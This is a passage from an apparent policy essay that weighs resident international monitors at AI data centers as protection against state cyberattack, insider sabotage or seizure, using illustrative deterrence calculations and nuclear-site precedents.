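If somebody did notice the attack, naming the attacker would probably take weeks or months. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, a tool from a European database of cyber incidents, shows that most public attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. Official accusations and legal cases take longer than other attributions.

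These figures probably make the process look faster than it would be for a secret state attack on an AI project. The database includes only incidents that somebody discovered, and it counts cases where hackers boasted about their own work, often soon afterwards. But governments have sometimes been fairly quick to assign blame. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems on the Viasat network in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence in May, and more than a dozen European Union states supported the accusation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Intelligence*. The accusation could still serve as punishment, but the modems had failed eleven weeks earlier, in the first hours of the invasion, when Ukraine most needed them.

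Early suspicions can also be wrong. According to American University, the Clinton administration suspected Iraq when hackers took control of more than 500 government and private computer systems in 1998. The hackers turned out to be teenagers in California and Israel.

Other governments also have to believe the accusation. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 public accusations by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, 109 of them American. The governments mentioned evidence in only some of these, and in very few did they say how confident they were. According to *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, governments form coalitions partly to make accusations based on secret evidence more credible. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents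 (EuRepoC) finds that truly joint attributions are exceptionally rare, although Rupp and Paulus found that the four governments increasingly coordinated theirs. The two may be counting different things, since governments can agree to make accusations on the same day without issuing a joint statement.

An international body could help here. Grindal, Kuerbis and Badiei, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, argue that new institutions need credibility and procedures, as well as technical skill, to go beyond one country accusing its adversary. But the investigators would not need to live at the site, since security companies already do much of this work remotely. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* says that attributions from outside government are often faster and more detailed than official ones.

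Resident monitors could help by copying the system logs before the operator or the host had time to edit them, and giving the copies to outside experts. This would slightly raise the chance of someone being blamed for a cyberattack. The monitors' presence would not act as a tripwire, though, because a cyberattack on a data center is very unlikely to hurt them.

#### Sabotage by insiders

The monitors would have a better chance of catching a technician who closed a cooling valve than an engineer who changed a few lines of code. Scher and Thiergart think that data centers' existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough to control what goes in and out if both sides could monitor them jointly, and that governments could arrange this within two years. Cameras pointed at the chips would also record who opened a cabinet and when.

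That could identify the saboteur but not whoever paid for the sabotage. A government will normally recruit a technician through an intermediary, so the technician may not know who the real employer is. Still, the risk of prison could deter the technician even if the sponsor had nothing to fear. Monitors could probably do more to reduce this threat than any of the other three.

Monitors would do little to stop the engineer, who could make the change from home with a valid password. They would also be under suspicion. If a pump failed an hour after a monitor walked past it, the claimant would want to know that monitor's nationality.

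#### Seizure

Soldiers at the gates would be obvious to everyone, so nobody would need to work out who they were. The monitors' governments might object strongly if the soldiers harmed the monitors, but they would have little reason to fight over the site if an attacker took it overnight and treated the monitors politely.

If soldiers seized a data center, monitors stationed there would mainly protect the new holder, just as foreign monitors at Zaporizhzhia would mainly discourage an attack by Ukraine. The side that lost the site would risk hurting the monitors if it bombed or tried to retake it. The monitors could still count the chips before and after the seizure and report whether the soldiers had removed any. They would be less useful for tracking the AI model, because someone could copy it without removing any hardware.

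The claimant could encrypt its models and keep the keys in another country. An occupier would still have the chips but could not use the models. This would reduce the gain from seizing the data center more reliably than the monitors could.

### When the attacker has much more to gain

The earlier deterrence condition compares an attacker's expected loss with its gain. In the first example, the gain was 10. Suppose instead that stopping a rival's decisive lead is worth 60, while the loss from blame is still 40 and the tripwire term is still zero. These figures are also invented.

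| Monitors | Expected cost of blame | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 60 | Attack |
| Will not name the attacker | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 60 | Attack |
| Will name the attacker if they can | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 60 | Attack |
| Certain to name the attacker | 1.0 × 40 = 40 | 60 | Attack |

Better cameras and faster reports would not deter this attack, because even an attacker certain to be blamed would lose less from the blame than it gained from the attack. Letting the monitors name attackers would still deter smaller attacks, worth between 8 and 24 to the attacker, such as a raid on a power line to slow the project for a week.

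#### Monitors from major powers

Now suppose the attacker would lose 100 by harming citizens of a major power. The monitors' ability to name attackers already accounts for 24, so the tripwire term has to exceed 36, which requires a more than 36% chance of harming a monitor. A missile aimed at the control room while a monitor was on duty might carry that much risk, but a cyberattack or a strike on a distant substation would carry far less.

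It would be hard to choose which country's citizens to station at the data center. The rival's own citizens would do little to deter it, because harming them wouldn't anger another country and the rival could quietly call them home before an attack. The claimant's citizens would add little deterrence, because the claimant would probably be furious about an attack even if none of them were hurt. As at Bushehr, the best tripwire would be people from a third major power that the rival feared and could talk to. But that power would also have to leave its people there when an attack seemed likely, and Russia withdrew most of its staff from Bushehr.

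#### If blame led to retaliation

An attacker might lose more than 40 if blamed for an open strike on a great power's most valuable project. *Against racing to AGI* warns that firing missiles at a data center could risk nuclear escalation, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls destroying data centers a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. If retaliation by the claimant raised that loss to 150, any chance of blame above 60 / 150 = 40% would deter the attack.

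A missile strike would almost certainly pass that threshold without monitors. A covert attack might pass it only with monitors, if they raised the chance of blame from 20% to 60%. An increase that large is plausible if a camera catches a technician whom investigators can link to a foreign government, but much less plausible for a cyberattack. Severe consequences for the blamed country also make a mistaken accusation more dangerous, since the claimant might retaliate against the wrong country.

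#### If the reports reassured the rival

Monitors could also reduce the rival's expected gain from attacking. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance the site is secretly working towards a decisive lead. Its expected gain from attacking is then 0.5 × 60 = 30. If the monitors check the training and find nothing, that chance falls, and it falls further the more likely they were to catch such work, as in the earlier calculation for inspectors.

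| Chance of catching secret work | Remaining chance of secret work | Expected gain from attacking | Silent monitors (cost 8) | Monitors who name attackers (cost 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks on training | 50% | 30 | Attack | Attack |
| 40% | 37.5% | 22.5 | Attack | No attack |
| 80% | 16.7% | 10 | Attack | No attack |
| 90% | 9.1% | 5.5 | No attack | No attack |

Here reassurance prevents the attack, whereas even certain blame failed to do so when the gain was 60. Monitors who also name attackers can prevent this attack with fairly poor checks on the training, while monitors who stay silent need very good ones.

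One team may not be able to both check the data center's work and investigate attacks on it. A rival that expects the monitors to accuse it may refuse to let them in or stop believing their clean reports. Grossi had a similar concern when he refused to name attackers in order to stay impartial. The governments could separate the jobs, as the chemical weapons inspectorate did for Syria, by leaving the checks to resident monitors and the investigations to an outside team.

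As with the inspectors, all this assumes that the monitors report no secret work on a decisive lead. If they found such work, the gain would return to 60 and the rival would attack in every row.

### Why monitors might be worth having

The best argument for monitors is that without them, the rival might attack by mistake because of the poor visibility that Arnold described in AI Frontiers. Resident monitors could check chips, cables and workload records every day, which would be especially useful at a site that could complete a banned training run in a few hours.

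The threat of attack could itself help monitors gain access. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the ability to sabotage a project gives a state leverage to demand inspections. A claimant might then accept monitors because it hoped their reports would remove the threat, not because it expected fear of harming them to deter an attack.

Monitors could also give early warning. They might notice that the operators had removed a limit on connections between groups of chips, or that a large delivery of chips did not match the declaration. If they reported this while the project was still weeks from breaking its limit, the rival could demand an explanation before it had to decide whether to attack. The agreement would need a procedure for this, with a deadline and perhaps a temporary shutdown, because otherwise the rival might use the warning only to time its attack.

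The host could also take warning from the monitors' movements. If a government suddenly recalled its citizens from the team, as several did from the OSCE mission in February 2022, the host could move people out and save copies of the work elsewhere.

Monitors could also help arrange repairs. The IAEA's local ceasefires succeeded because Russia and Ukraine both benefited from restoring power to the plant. A rival that wanted the data center stopped would not have that motive. But it might prefer monitored repairs to the claimant building a new site in secret, especially if the damaged site had kept to its limits. If the damage came from an unrelated war nearby, an agreement would be easier, since the two armies might not care what the chips were doing.

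### Why they might fail or make things worse

The biggest obstacle to protecting a data center this way is that attackers would have no radiation to fear. Both sides at Zaporizhzhia would suffer from a serious release, and the danger of contaminating the Gulf probably helped protect Bushehr. If a data center burned, its owner would lose a great deal of money and its customers would lose service, but the rival's territory would be unharmed. Some people who fear superintelligence even think that leaving the machines running would be more dangerous than destroying them. The monitors would therefore have to provide much of the restraint themselves.

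Spying would also be a serious problem. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that human inspectors may leak secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says inspections should not undermine trade secrets. A resident monitor would have months to learn routines, get to know the staff and find out which engineers are in debt. Monitors from major powers would deter attacks most, but their governments would also have the most to gain from the secrets. Monitors from small countries would be easier to trust with access, but an attacker might worry less about hurting them.

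The claimant could also use the monitors as shields by housing them beside the chips, then race for superintelligence in the hope that the rival would not dare to attack. The more their presence deterred attacks, the more tempting this would be. If relations broke down, the claimant or the host could hold the monitors hostage. Russian-backed authorities detained OSCE staff in 2022 despite the staff's official mandate.

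The rules could require the monitors to leave if the operators kept them out of a listed room for, say, 48 hours. That would stop the claimant from using the monitors to protect work they were not allowed to see. But the rival would probably take their departure as a sign that the project was close to success, so a dispute over access could lead to an attack. Pausing the training while the governments argued would be safer, if the monitors could confirm that the chips were idle.

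That confirmation would depend on access. The host would control visas, gates and electricity, and the claimant's staff would control the computers. A neutral host at peace would at least let the monitors fly in and out, without a convoy across a front line. But a host that depended on the claimant for money or protection might not insist on opening a room that the claimant wanted closed. Like the IAEA's team outside the turbine halls at Zaporizhzhia, the monitors could then report that they had been kept out, but not what was inside.
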